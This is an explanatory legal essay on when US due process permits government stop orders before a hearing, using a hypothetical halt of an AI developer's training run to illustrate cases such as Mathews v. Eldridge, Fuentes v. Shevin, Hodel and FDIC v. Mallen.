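# Due process limits on summary stop orders issued without a prior hearing

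## What does due process ordinarily require before the government stops a business?

A summary stop order is a government order to stop an activity, and it takes effect before the recipient has had a hearing. Suppose that on a Friday evening a federal official calls a company that is building an AI model and tells it to stop its training run immediately. A training run is the continuous computation that produces the model, and it often lasts weeks or months. The company has seen no evidence and has had no chance to object that the official is wrong about what the model can do or has confused it with another one. Even if the company's lawyers are in court by Monday, its computers will have been idle all weekend.

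US law allows some orders of this kind, under conditions that come mainly from procedural due process, the constitutional rule that government must use fair procedures before or after taking life, liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive any person of these "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment forbids the states to do so. Courts have long counted companies as persons under both amendments, at least where property is concerned, so due process applies whether the official on the telephone is federal or state.

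### Which losses count

The government owes fair procedures, such as a hearing, only to someone who stands to lose a protected liberty or property interest.

The property that due process protects includes more than land, money and machines. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it included a security guard's job. James Loudermill worked for a school board, and the job was his property because Ohio law let public employers dismiss such workers only for cause, such as dishonesty or neglect of duty. The Court explained that the Constitution does not itself create property interests, which come from an independent source such as state law. If Ohio had let the board dismiss guards without cause, Loudermill would have had no property in the job.

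The Court held that a legislature may decline to create a property interest, but once it has created one, the Constitution sets the minimum procedure for taking it away. It rejected the employers' argument that the employee had to accept the Ohio statute's procedure for ending the job because the same statute protected the job. Congress therefore could not cure an unfair way of stopping a business by writing it into the statute that licenses the business.

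Licences can be property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the legal scholar Charles Reich on how much modern wealth takes the form of entitlements, such as a car dealer's franchise, a doctor's licence, an airline's routes or a television station's channel. The Court refused to treat welfare as a privilege that the state could withdraw as it pleased.

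Liberty, the looser category, covers physical freedom and, as courts read it, the freedom to follow a lawful occupation. Damage to reputation can sometimes count as a loss of liberty. Loudermill argued that the charge of dishonesty had deprived him of liberty while it remained unresolved, but he lost on that point because he had not alleged that the board published its reasons. A developer's chips are plainly property, but it is harder to say whether continuing a training run is itself a protected interest.

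### Notice, a hearing and a neutral decision-maker

Due process ordinarily requires at least three things before the government takes away a protected interest: notice of the planned action and the reasons for it, a chance to respond, and a neutral decision-maker. In *Loudermill*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older description of the opportunity for a prior hearing as "the root requirement" and kept the original italics on *before*.

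A prior hearing is any chance to answer the government's case, orally or in writing, before the order takes effect. It need not take place in a courtroom. The amount of hearing the government owes ranges widely, and the two cases already introduced are near opposite ends of that range.

*Goldberg* sets a demanding standard. Before New York City cut off welfare payments, a caseworker discussed the doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor reviewed the file. A letter then gave the reasons and allowed seven days to ask a higher official for a review, with a written statement if the recipient wanted to send one. After the cut-off, the recipient could demand a full hearing before an independent state officer and, if successful, collect everything the city had wrongly withheld. The U.S. Supreme Court still found the procedure inadequate because the recipient could not appear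 in person before the official who decided, or question adverse witnesses. Many recipients could not write effectively, and many disputes depended on who was telling the truth. Above all, stopping the money might deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court also required an impartial decision-maker. Earlier involvement in the case would not always disqualify an official, but nobody who had taken part in the decision under review should judge it. Under that rule, the official who telephoned the developer should not decide whether the call was justified.

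*Loudermill* required much less. The board dismissed its guard by letter, without asking for an explanation, after finding that he had not disclosed a 1968 grand larceny conviction on his job application. He had thought the conviction was for a misdemeanour, not a felony. A referee recommended reinstatement on appeal, but the civil service commission upheld the dismissal. In the companion case, another board fired a bus mechanic, Richard Donnelly, for failing an eye examination, and the commission eventually reinstated him without back pay. The U.S. Supreme Court held that each man should have had notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence and an opportunity to give his side of the story before losing his job. Because Ohio provided a full hearing afterwards, the pre-dismissal procedure needed to be only "an initial check against mistaken decisions", enough to establish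 reasonable grounds for the charges and the proposed action.

The Court gave two reasons for requiring even a short exchange before a dismissal. First, dismissals often depend on disputed facts, and hearing from the employee helps the employer get them right. Second, even when nobody disputes the facts, dismissal may be the wrong response, and the employee has the best chance of persuading the decision-maker of this before the dismissal takes effect. Similarly, a developer might concede everything an official says about a model and still have a good argument for a narrower measure than a full halt. The Court added that an employer who saw a real hazard in keeping someone at work could suspend the employee with pay. A regulator that stops a company's computers has no ready equivalent unless it is willing to pay for the idle time.

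Notice must tell recipients enough to let them respond, which was an issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency posted a letter on social media accusing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, of mortgage fraud. Within half an hour President Trump had posted that Cook must resign, and five days later he sent a letter firing her. The government suggested that Cook had received due process, but the majority said she should have had at least some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026) reported that social media posts calling on her to resign were not enough. The majority relied on the statute that protects Federal Reserve governors and did not decide Cook's constitutional argument, so the decision does not control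 a company's due process claim. It still indicates what the present Court considers minimal notice, and a bare telephone call to "stop now" would fall short of that.

### How much procedure is due: *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Between the welfare recipient's oral hearing and the security guard's chance to explain himself lies a wide range, and in *Goldberg* Justice Hugo Black had already complained in dissent that nothing indicated what "tomorrow's balance" would be. Six years later Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, gave the balance the form that courts still use. Writing for the majority, Justice Lewis Powell listed three factors:

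1. the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how far extra or different safeguards would probably reduce that risk;
3. "the Government's interest, including the function involved", and also any "fiscal and administrative burdens" that the extra procedure would bring.

Roughly, due process requires an extra safeguard when the total harm from the mistakes it would prevent outweighs the burden it would place on the government and the public. Judges decide this by comparing the case before them with earlier ones, as Powell did, rather than by assigning numbers.

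George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then sent him a letter saying it had tentatively concluded that his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more information. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency disagreed, and in July he learned that his payments would stop at the end of the month. He could ask for reconsideration and then a full hearing, but only after the payments had stopped. He sued instead, relying on *Goldberg*, and two lower courts agreed that the full hearing had to come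 first.

Powell began his analysis of the private interest by noting that a claimant who eventually won would receive all the missed payments. Eldridge's interest was therefore in receiving uninterrupted income while he waited. An interruption could cause hardship, since the wait exceeded a year and a disabled worker could hardly take a temporary job. But disability benefits, unlike welfare, were not based on financial need, and a family that fell below subsistence could turn to other public assistance.

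In assessing the risk of error, Powell noted that the decision to end benefits rested mostly on reports by medical specialists. Such evidence can be presented well in writing, and a claimant's honesty is seldom the central issue. Eldridge could also see his file, read a summary of the evidence and reply before the cut-off, so an oral hearing was likely to catch few additional mistakes. The reversal rates were inconclusive. Reviewers had reversed 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions but only 3.3% of all decisions, and because claimants could add new medical evidence on appeal, a reversal did not prove that the original decision had been wrong when made. Powell also based his assessment on typical cases rather than the rare one in which credibility mattered.

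The government's interest was in avoiding the cost of many more hearings and of paying ineligible people in the meantime. Almost everyone facing a cut-off would ask for a hearing if payments continued until then. Powell said that cost mattered but could not decide the case alone, and he gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who had designed the system. The Court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two.

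In dissent, Justice William Brennan disputed the first step, writing that it was speculation to call the loss limited and that the record suggested otherwise. A lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and creditors had taken back the furniture, so Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed. Back payments would not have undone these harms. The objection points to a weakness in the test, because the result depends heavily on how a judge describes the loss, and judges tend to describe it by its typical size.

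In *Mathews*, Eldridge had notice, reasons, access to the evidence and a chance to reply in writing before his payments stopped. He lost only his claim to an oral, trial-like hearing at that stage, so the case should not be read as approval for acting first and hearing objections later. The developer on Friday evening has had none of the protections Eldridge received.

### Orders after, before and without a hearing

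An agency that wants to stop a business normally tells the company what it has found, hears its response and reaches a decision before the company has to stop. An order that takes effect after a hearing raises few due process problems if the hearing was fair. The drawback is that the activity continues during the proceedings.

A temporary order that takes effect before a hearing reverses the usual sequence. The company must stop first, and it can answer the government's case at a later hearing that decides whether the order stays in place. Courts can uphold this kind of summary stop order, and the Supreme Court has long accepted the reversed sequence in some emergencies.

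In *Mathews*, Powell wrote that the Court had consistently required some form of hearing before anyone finally loses a property interest. If the Friday official sets no end date and names nobody to hear objections, the order is hard to defend as temporary, whatever it is called.

An order that is provisional on paper can also have permanent effects. Powell wrote that a claim to a prior hearing rests on the proposition that a later one cannot give full relief. Missed benefit payments can be made later with most of their value intact, but when a stoppage destroys something that no later ruling can restore, the case for hearing the company beforehand is stronger.

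A company that cannot wait for the agency's own hearing may ask a court for a stay, which suspends an order while its lawfulness is being decided, or an injunction, which orders someone to do something or refrain from it. Such suits against federal agencies are usually brought under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which sets default procedures for agencies and lets courts review what they do. In Cook's case, a district court issued a preliminary injunction keeping her in office while her suit went on, and the government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stay that injunction. To get a stay, the government had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win its appeal and would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. It failed to show that it was likely to win, and Cook kept her seat.

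## When may the government act first and hold the hearing later?

Courts let officials act before a hearing when waiting would expose the public to serious harm or give someone time to put property out of reach. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this exception to the destruction of 47 barrels of poultry.

### Bad food, a suspect bank and misleading labels

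On 2 October 1906, Chicago health officials went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded barrels of poultry, saying that it had gone bad and that they meant to destroy it. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food. The company that ran the warehouse refused, saying the poultry was wholesome and would keep for another three months. The officials then stopped all goods from entering or leaving the warehouse, which held goods worth about $2 million on average, and threatened to arrest anyone who tried to move them. The company sued, arguing that due process required a hearing before the city destroyed the food.

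The Court upheld the ordinance because rotten food kept for sale was a dangerous nuisance and the state had a duty to protect people from eating it. The owner could have a hearing afterwards by suing for damages. The inspectors' finding would not bind the owner in that suit, and the inspectors would lose unless they persuaded a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. The company's lawyer objected that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence. The burden of proof on the inspectors partly answers this objection, because they would lose if nobody could show what had been in the barrels.

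The company had a better argument about urgency, since frozen poultry could wait for a hearing. The Court replied that someone would have to guard the barrels until then, which would cost money and might not work. It added that the emergency need only be one that "would fairly appeal to the reasonable discretion of the legislature", and that courts would not review the legislature's choice. But the Court said the officials' blockade of the whole warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". That remark was not a holding, because the company's lawyer had set aside the complaint about the blockade to get a ruling on the ordinance. Still, it is a warning to any regulator that shuts an entire company to stop one activity.

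An investigation can itself harm a bank, because depositors who hear of it may withdraw their money before anyone has established the facts. On 20 May 1946 a federal agency appointed a conservator to take over the management of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association. He took possession at once, without notice or a hearing. The agency's charges included falsified records and a director's removal of a $50,000 cashier's check during an examination. Shareholders sued, alleging malice, and a lower court removed the conservator without a trial.

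In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Robert Jackson called the procedure "drastic" but accepted it because of "the impossibility of preserving credit during an investigation" and because bank supervisors had almost always worked this way. The association had fourteen days to demand a hearing, where it could argue for the conservator's removal. The agency that had brought the charges would also judge them, but the Court refused to assume that the hearing would be unfair. It left open whether a court could review the result, and it suggested there might be remedies if regulators maliciously destroyed an institution's credit.

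*Fahey* is a weaker precedent for other industries than for banking. Jackson relied on the history and customs of banking, and AI development has nothing comparable. He also held that an association that had accepted a federal charter could not attack the conditions attached to it, which would not apply to a company without a charter. Acting quickly also does not always protect confidence. The U.S. Court of Appeals' *Home Loan Bank Board v. Mallonee* recounts the shareholders' complaint, which alleged that the conservatorship itself had caused large withdrawals.

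The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950) extended the exception to a product that nobody claimed was harmful. Nutrilite was a food supplement whose salesmen had used a booklet claiming that it cured or greatly helped dozens of complaints, including asthma and deafness. A federal statute normally allowed the government only one seizure suit at a time over the same misleading label. Officials could seize many shipments at once if they had probable cause to believe that the product was dangerous or that its label was fraudulent or would materially mislead buyers. The distributor repeatedly revised the booklet, but officials still found it misleading. They had Nutrilite seized eleven times between September and December 1948.

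Justice William Douglas, writing for the majority, accepted that such seizures could do irreparable damage to a business, but he wrote that a criminal indictment could too, and a grand jury issues one without hearing the accused. Each seizure of Nutrilite opened a lawsuit in which the distributor could have a full hearing, with a jury if it wanted one, and it could combine all eleven suits into a single trial. Douglas thought a hearing "at some stage" was enough when only property was at stake. He left it to Congress to decide whether misleading labels called for such speed.

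Jackson, who had written *Fahey*, dissented. The trial court had found, after a trial with a 1,500-page record, that the government had brought suits across the country to harass the distributor and injure its business before any of them could be tried. It had also found no emergency, because Nutrilite was at worst harmless and had been on the market for years with the department's knowledge. Jackson objected that the majority had not addressed these findings. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the majority about the Constitution, but he would have let a court hear the claim that officials had abused their discretion. *Ewing* remains the government's best authority for acting first whenever Congress permits it, but the trial court's findings are a good reason to be wary of that position.

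### The three conditions in *Fuentes v. Shevin*

Until 1972 the Court had mostly decided these cases one at a time. It then set out what they had in common, in a dispute about household goods. Florida and Pennsylvania let a seller who claimed that a customer had missed payments send a sheriff to take the goods back, among them a stove, a stereo and a bed. No official checked whether the claim was sound. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both laws by four votes to three. It said that situations justifying a postponed hearing "must be truly unusual", and it found three conditions in the earlier cases:

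1. The seizure was "directly necessary to secure an important governmental or general public interest".
2. There was "a special need for very prompt action".
3. A government official had started the seizure, after judging that the particular case called for it under "a narrowly drawn statute".

The Court's examples were contaminated food, misbranded drugs, bank failure, tax collection and the needs of a war. The laws the sellers relied on met none of the conditions. They served private gain, they applied whether or not a customer was about to hide the goods, and they let a private party have the sheriff seize the goods while the state acted "largely in the dark".

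The Court also refused to accept the ordinary time and expense of a hearing as a reason for skipping it. Four years later, *Mathews* allowed courts to weigh administrative cost, but an agency still does not show an emergency by saying only that hearings are slow.

The U.S. Supreme Court partly retreated from *Fuentes* in *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974). It upheld a Louisiana law that let a creditor have disputed goods taken before a hearing, because a judge controlled the process from beginning to end. Justice Powell thought it fair to say that the Court had overruled *Fuentes* to some extent. That retreat concerned private creditors, and the three conditions survived for seizures by the government. The protection also covers corporations. In *North Georgia Finishing v. Di-Chem* (1975), the Court struck down a procedure for freezing a debtor's money and said it made no difference that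 the money was a corporation's large bank account.

### Could the property disappear?

The Court soon applied the conditions to a seizure by police. In early May 1972, Puerto Rican authorities found marijuana on a yacht that Pearson Yacht Leasing had rented to two local residents. On 11 July the police seized the yacht without warning, under a law that let the government keep vessels used to carry drugs. Pearson had not known about the marijuana and learned of the seizure only when it tried to repossess the yacht for unpaid rent.

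In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a yacht without a prior hearing. The seizure prevented further illegal use and gave the local courts power over the yacht, so a forfeiture case could proceed. With advance warning, someone could have sailed it to another jurisdiction, hidden it or destroyed it. Public officials with no private claim to the yacht had decided to seize it.

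The law gave the owner fairly generous remedies. The police had to give notice within ten days of the seizure, and anyone with an interest in the yacht then had fifteen days to sue. An owner who sued could post a bond for the yacht's value and have it back during the case. If the court found the seizure illegal, the government owed the appraised value or the auction price, whichever was higher, with 6% interest. Pearson got none of these remedies because the police had notified only the two residents, who had registered the yacht, and the deadline to sue passed.

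Douglas, who had written *Ewing*, dissented this time. He questioned the special need for prompt action when the police had waited two months after finding the marijuana. As far as he could tell, they had found a single cigarette. The majority did not discuss the delay. It reasoned that people can generally sail a yacht away once they have been warned, and it did not require evidence that the two lessees were about to do so.

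In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government should have given Good notice and a hearing before seizing his house. Police in Hawaii had found 89 pounds of marijuana at the home in 1985, and a state court convicted him. Four years later, federal agents seized the house and four acres of land without telling him first. A magistrate judge had issued a warrant ex parte, meaning after hearing only the government's side. The warrant was not enough, because the government was taking control of the property as its own, not preserving evidence of a crime. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), Justice Anthony Kennedy contrasted the house with a yacht, which can be moved, and wrote that "real property cannot abscond". If officials feared that Good would sell or damage the house, they could have asked a court for a narrower order forbidding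 him to do so.

In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even a partial and temporary loss of property rights can trigger due process, and that Connecticut had violated it. After a fist fight, John DiGiovanni prepared to sue Brian Doehr for assault and asked a Connecticut court for a $75,000 attachment on Doehr's house, a legal claim that would secure the money if DiGiovanni won. He supported the request with an affidavit of five one-sentence paragraphs. A judge approved it two days later, and Doehr heard of it only after the sheriff had carried out the attachment. Doehr could still live in the house, but the attachment made it harder to sell or mortgage.

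DiGiovanni had not alleged that Doehr was about to sell the house, borrow against it or otherwise put it beyond reach, so nothing justified attaching it before Doehr was heard. The risk of error was also high, because a judge who reads only one man's account of a fight is unlikely to be able to tell who started it. Connecticut offered a prompt hearing after the attachment, but the Court said that a later hearing "would not cure the temporary deprivation that an earlier hearing might have prevented". This is hard to reconcile with *Ewing*, where a hearing at some stage was enough. The easiest explanation is that DiGiovanni wanted security for his own lawsuit, whereas Congress wanted to protect buyers from misleading labels while the courts decided.

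These cases differ in what could have happened during a hearing. The poultry could have been eaten, savers could have emptied the bank, and salesmen could have gone on selling Nutrilite as a cure. Good's and Doehr's houses would still have been there when the hearing ended. The value of the property explains much less, since the Court allowed the seizure of an innocent company's $19,800 yacht but refused to allow a claim against a house whose owner kept living there.

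### Stopping an activity before it does harm

Most of these cases concern the seizure of property, whereas a regulator that halts a training run stops an activity. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981). The federal statute in that case required the Secretary of the Interior to order an immediate stop to all or part of a surface mine when an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Congress had in mind disasters such as the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a dam of coal waste collapsed in West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless.

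A district court had barred inspectors from issuing these orders because it considered the criteria too subjective. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that protecting public health and safety was a "paramount governmental interest" and that the statute was specific enough to control inspectors and reduce mistakes. The statute defined an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine's permit area before anyone could correct it. A risk of death or serious injury met the statute's test if a rational person would not accept exposure to the danger for as long as the correction took. The regulations treated environmental harm as significant if it was appreciable and could not be repaired immediately.

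Under this standard, urgency depends on whether the harm would occur before the mine could fix the problem. A violation that posed no such threat led to a notice and a reasonable time for repairs, and the Secretary could order a stop only if the operator missed the deadline. The same comparison would help a court assess an order to a developer. Calling a model "dangerous" does not establish whether the harm could happen this weekend or only after the company releases the model next spring.

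The mine operator also had several ways to object. It could ask the Secretary for temporary relief at once, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. If the Secretary refused, the operator could go to court. The order lapsed after thirty days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine, and the operator could have a formal hearing followed by judicial review. The district court had wanted the Secretary to answer within 24 hours, but the Supreme Court kept the five-day limit because nobody had shown that it was unreasonable, that it had harmed a particular operator, or that a faster answer was practicable. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court addressed the separate question of how long an agency may take over the later hearing itself.

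### Is any claim of emergency enough?

An official who declares an emergency fails the third *Fuentes* condition unless a statute identifies the kind of problem that needs fast action. The Court accepted claims of urgency about poultry in cold storage, harmless vitamins and a yacht that police had left alone for two months. In each case, a legislature had already decided that such problems needed fast action, and courts defer heavily to that judgment. So the Friday call to the developer would need a statute that says what sort of danger justifies a halt.

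A statute is not always enough either. In *Good*, the government had both a statute and a judge's warrant, but it still lost because there was no urgent need to seize a house. The attachment of Doehr's house also failed, although a Connecticut statute authorized it and a judge had approved it. The Court lets a legislature decide how much risk the public should bear while a company is being heard, but it decides for itself whether the kind of property involved poses such a risk.

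Courts give officials considerable discretion when they apply an emergency statute to particular facts. In *Ewing*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a district court could not review the finding of probable cause separately, before the seizure suits were heard. If judges could halt the seizures until they had studied the evidence, the public would lose the quick protection that Congress had provided. But a company facing a weak or even malicious finding may have to absorb the damage first and prove its case later. Justice Jackson raised this objection in dissent, and the majority did not really answer it.

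An emergency order that turns out to be wrong does not violate due process for that reason alone. In *Hodel*, inspectors had issued three immediate stop orders against one company, which suffered significant losses before officials overturned the orders on appeal. The district court saw this as evidence that the system was unfair, but the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the appeals worked, since some mistakes will occur in any programme that allows action before a hearing. Because the companies had challenged the statute as a whole, the Court had to decide whether its procedure could provide due process at all, and one bad order was not enough to show that it could not. An operator challenging a single order could still argue that the facts did not meet the statutory standard.

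The remedy determines whether the company recovers its losses. Chicago's inspectors would have had to pay if the poultry had been good, and Puerto Rico promised to pay the value of a wrongly seized yacht, with interest. In *Hodel*, the Court upheld the stop orders without requiring the government to pay for days lost to a mistaken order. The Court added in a footnote that "a different case might be presented" by a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action in an agency's use of its emergency power, but that three overturned orders were "far from sufficient" to show such a pattern.

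## After FDIC v. Mallen, how soon must the hearing come and how strong must the evidence be?

A hearing held after a stop order is of little use to a company if most of the harm happens before the hearing ends. *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) is the leading Supreme Court case on how soon the hearing must come. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises some banks, had suspended an Iowa bank president without a hearing because he was under indictment. The Court unanimously upheld a procedure that could keep him out of his bank for 90 days after he asked for a hearing. It relied heavily on the fact that a grand jury, not the FDIC, had found reason to believe he had committed a crime.

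### The first version of the law

In 1966 Congress authorized bank regulators to suspend bank officers charged with a felony involving dishonesty or breach of trust. The regulator needed only to send written notice, and the suspension lasted until the criminal case ended or the regulator lifted it. The statute, 12 U.S.C. 1818(g), offered no hearing at any stage, and another subsection barred courts from reviewing the suspension.

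In February 1974 the FDIC used this power against Bernard Feinberg, who had been president of a Chicago bank for fourteen years. *Feinberg v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (Tamm, 1975) recounts that a grand jury had indicted him nine months earlier over an alleged scheme to avoid property taxes with building permits altered to show occupied buildings as demolished. Because of the suspension, he lost his job and could not vote his shares, although he owned 28% of the bank and managed another 23% for his brother's estate. He had asked for a hearing beforehand, but the FDIC replied that it would serve no useful purpose.

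In *Feinberg v. Federal Deposit Ins. Corp* (1976), the FDIC argued that the indictment had already settled the only real question, whether there was probable cause to believe that Feinberg had committed the crime. Judge Charles Richey, writing for a three-judge court, rejected this argument. The statute said that the FDIC "may" suspend an officer, so someone had to decide whether the alleged crime involved dishonesty and whether suspending this officer would protect confidence in the bank. The FDIC's own conduct supported this. After suspending Feinberg, it had heard from two other bankers and decided not to suspend one of them, who was charged with misapplying bank funds, because the practice was common in the industry. A criminal trial would not answer either question and would come too late to prevent the damage.

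The court still did not require a hearing before the suspension, because the public interest in quick action was strong. It required an "immediate" hearing afterwards, with notice, a lawyer, written submissions, oral argument and a statement of reasons, but not live witnesses. The statute provided none of this, so in August 1976 the court declared it unconstitutional to that extent and blocked the suspension. By then Feinberg mainly stood to regain the right to vote his shares, because a criminal conviction in 1975 already barred him from returning as president.

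Congress rewrote the provision in 1978. A regulator could suspend an indicted officer only if the officer's continued service might threaten depositors' interests or public confidence in the bank. The officer had 30 days to request a hearing. The regulator then had 30 days to hold it and another 60 to announce a decision, with reasons if it went against the officer. Officers could submit written material and argue orally, but the regulator decided whether to hear witnesses.

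### Mallen's suspension, day by day

James Mallen ran the Farmers State Bank in Kanawha, Iowa. On 10 December 1986 a federal grand jury charged him with two counts of making false statements. In 1982 he had allegedly left his interests in two other businesses off a financial statement and failed to report certain loans on an FDIC questionnaire.

The FDIC issued the suspension ex parte on 20 January 1987 and served it on 26 January. Four days later, Mallen's lawyer asked for an immediate hearing with witnesses. The FDIC's regional counsel first proposed a hearing without witnesses, no earlier than 25 February, but the date later moved up to 18 February. The FDIC said it could have issued a written decision within 30 days of the hearing, although the statute allowed it much longer.

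| Step | At the FDIC's own pace | Latest date under the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen requests a hearing | 30 January 1987 | 30 January 1987 |
| Hearing | 18 February (day 19) | 1 March (day 30) |
| Written decision | 20 March (day 49) | 30 April (day 90) |

The 90 days run from the request for a hearing, so an officer who took the full 30 days to ask could wait until 120 days after the suspension for a decision. The FDIC's regulations also kept the record open for five days after the hearing, and the agency counted its 60 days from then, which brought the maximum to 95 days from the request.

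Mallen sued on 6 February, before the hearing, and on 17 February Chief Judge Donald O'Brien (1987), in *Mallen v. Federal Deposit Insurance*, blocked the suspension. O'Brien accepted that the FDIC could suspend Mallen before hearing him, although he remarked that it had not acted swiftly, having waited a month and a half after the indictment. He objected mainly to how long the FDIC could then take to decide. Mallen's criminal trial was due to start on 16 March and last about a week, but the FDIC's rules let it put off a decision until 24 April. By then its decision would hardly matter, because an acquittal would end the suspension and a conviction would keep Mallen out of banking. O'Brien called the hearing "a toothless remedy" that worked only if the agency chose to be quick.

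O'Brien also objected that the FDIC had not explained why it needed so long or why Mallen in particular was a threat, since its order only repeated the statutory standard. He thought that removing a small-town bank's president of ten years might alarm customers more than leaving him in place, and that Mallen should be able to call witnesses at some point. Ten days after losing, the FDIC offered a hearing on 9 March and a written decision by 8 April. O'Brien called this a step in the right direction but said it came too late and that Mallen should not have to prepare for an agency hearing a week before his criminal trial.

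### Why the Court accepted 90 days

The FDIC appealed directly to the U.S. Supreme Court, which reversed O'Brien's ruling on 31 May 1988. By then Mallen had been convicted on both counts, and Iowa's banking superintendent had put his bank into receivership.

Mallen no longer argued that he should have had a prior hearing, so the Court approved that part of the procedure without anyone opposing it. Justice John Paul Stevens nevertheless gave a reason. In limited cases that demand prompt action, the government may postpone the hearing if it has an important interest and there is "substantial assurance" that the action is not baseless. For judging the delay afterwards, he listed three considerations, which he drew partly from the *Mathews* test:

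1. the importance of the private interest and the harm that delay does to it;
2. the government's justification for the delay, and how it relates to the interest behind the original action;
3. the likelihood that the interim decision was a mistake.

In Mallen, the Court agreed that losing a livelihood is serious, but it thought the suspension added little to the damage the indictment had already done to Mallen's reputation. It also suggested that a suspended officer benefits from some delay, because the standard for continuing a suspension was so easy to meet that an agency deciding in a hurry would probably leave it in place. This is a fair point about an officer with a complicated defence, but it is less persuasive for someone who could show in an afternoon that the agency had made a mistake.

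The Supreme Court reasoned that the risk to depositors that justified removing Mallen quickly also justified keeping him out until the FDIC had weighed the evidence. O'Brien had wanted the FDIC to explain why it needed so much time, but the Court accepted Congress's judgment that some cases would take 30 days to prepare and another 60 to decide.

The Court first concluded that 90 days was "not so long that it will always violate due process". It then said more firmly that the interest in confidence in banks, together with an indictment for a crime of dishonesty, justified a suspension of up to 90 days without a ruling. Mallen had challenged the procedure before it finished, so the Court did not have to decide the case of an officer who had actually waited that long. It could also point to the hearing the FDIC had scheduled for day 19.

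The Court considered the approaching criminal trial "quite irrelevant," although it had seemed very important to O'Brien. An acquittal would remove the basis for the suspension and a conviction would strengthen it, so the trial gave Mallen a second chance to clear his name without reducing his chance to do so at the FDIC hearing. That is true, but Richey's earlier objection still has some force, because a criminal trial decides whether an officer is guilty, while the FDIC's hearing was supposed to decide whether the officer was a danger to the bank in the meantime.

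Mallen's argument about witnesses failed mostly because he sued before the hearing officer had ruled on whether to admit oral testimony, which the officer had the power to do. The Court was willing to assume that some hearings of this kind require testimony, and even that Mallen's did. But it found "no inexorable requirement" of oral testimony in every agency proceeding, and it would not strike down a statute merely because an official might apply it unfairly. A company in the same position would do better to tell the agency what each witness would add, and to get a refusal on the record before it sues.

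### What the indictment added

The Court introduced the third consideration, the risk of a mistake, with the words "perhaps most significantly". The grand jury's indictment reduced that risk in two ways.

The Court relied first on the source of the indictment. A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether a prosecutor has enough evidence to bring a serious charge, and the FDIC did not control it. The Court reasoned that an independent body's finding of probable cause showed that the suspension was not arbitrary. Such a finding is enough to arrest someone, so it should also be enough to suspend him from a job. But a grand jury does not hear from the accused as a trial court does, so the assurance came from its independence and not from any challenge to the evidence against Mallen.

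An indictment is also public. Congress was worried about depositors losing confidence, and depositors who learn that a grand jury has charged their bank's president with dishonesty may lose it whether or not he is guilty. The indictment was therefore a large part of the danger as well as evidence of it. This reasoning would not apply to an order based on a physical or technical hazard, because accusing a company of running something unsafe does not make it any less safe.

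The grand jury had not considered whether Mallen's continued service threatened the bank in 1987. The FDIC made that finding alone and, as O'Brien had complained, without written reasons. The Court accepted this, observing that almost any officer indicted for dishonesty would meet such a permissive standard. Under a stricter standard, the agency would have more left to prove after an indictment.

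### A drug test and a horse trainer

Evidence from inside the government can also be enough to support a summary order for a short time. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the suspension of John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer in New York. Two days after his horse raced on 22 June 1976, an official told him that a urine test had found a drug in it. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. But state rules presumed that a trainer whose horse failed a test had either drugged it or guarded it carelessly, unless the evidence showed otherwise. On 8 July the racing authorities suspended his licence for 15 days, starting on 10 July.

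Five justices held that the state could impose this interim suspension on probable cause. The state could rely on its testing official's word, "although untested and not beyond error", without first resolving conflicting evidence. That standard is easy to meet, but Barchi had known about the allegation for 16 days before the suspension took effect, and he had more than one opportunity to give investigators his side of the story. The developer who gets a call on Friday evening has had neither advance notice nor a chance to respond, so *Barchi* is weak support for stopping a company on an agency's own test without warning.

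All nine justices agreed the procedure after the suspension was inadequate. The statute set no date for the hearing, gave the racing board 30 days after the hearing to rule, and kept the suspension in force throughout. Barchi would probably have served his full 15-day suspension before the state had to prove anything. The state offered no reason for the delay, and the Court thought the state had as much interest as Barchi in finding out quickly whether its trainers were honest.

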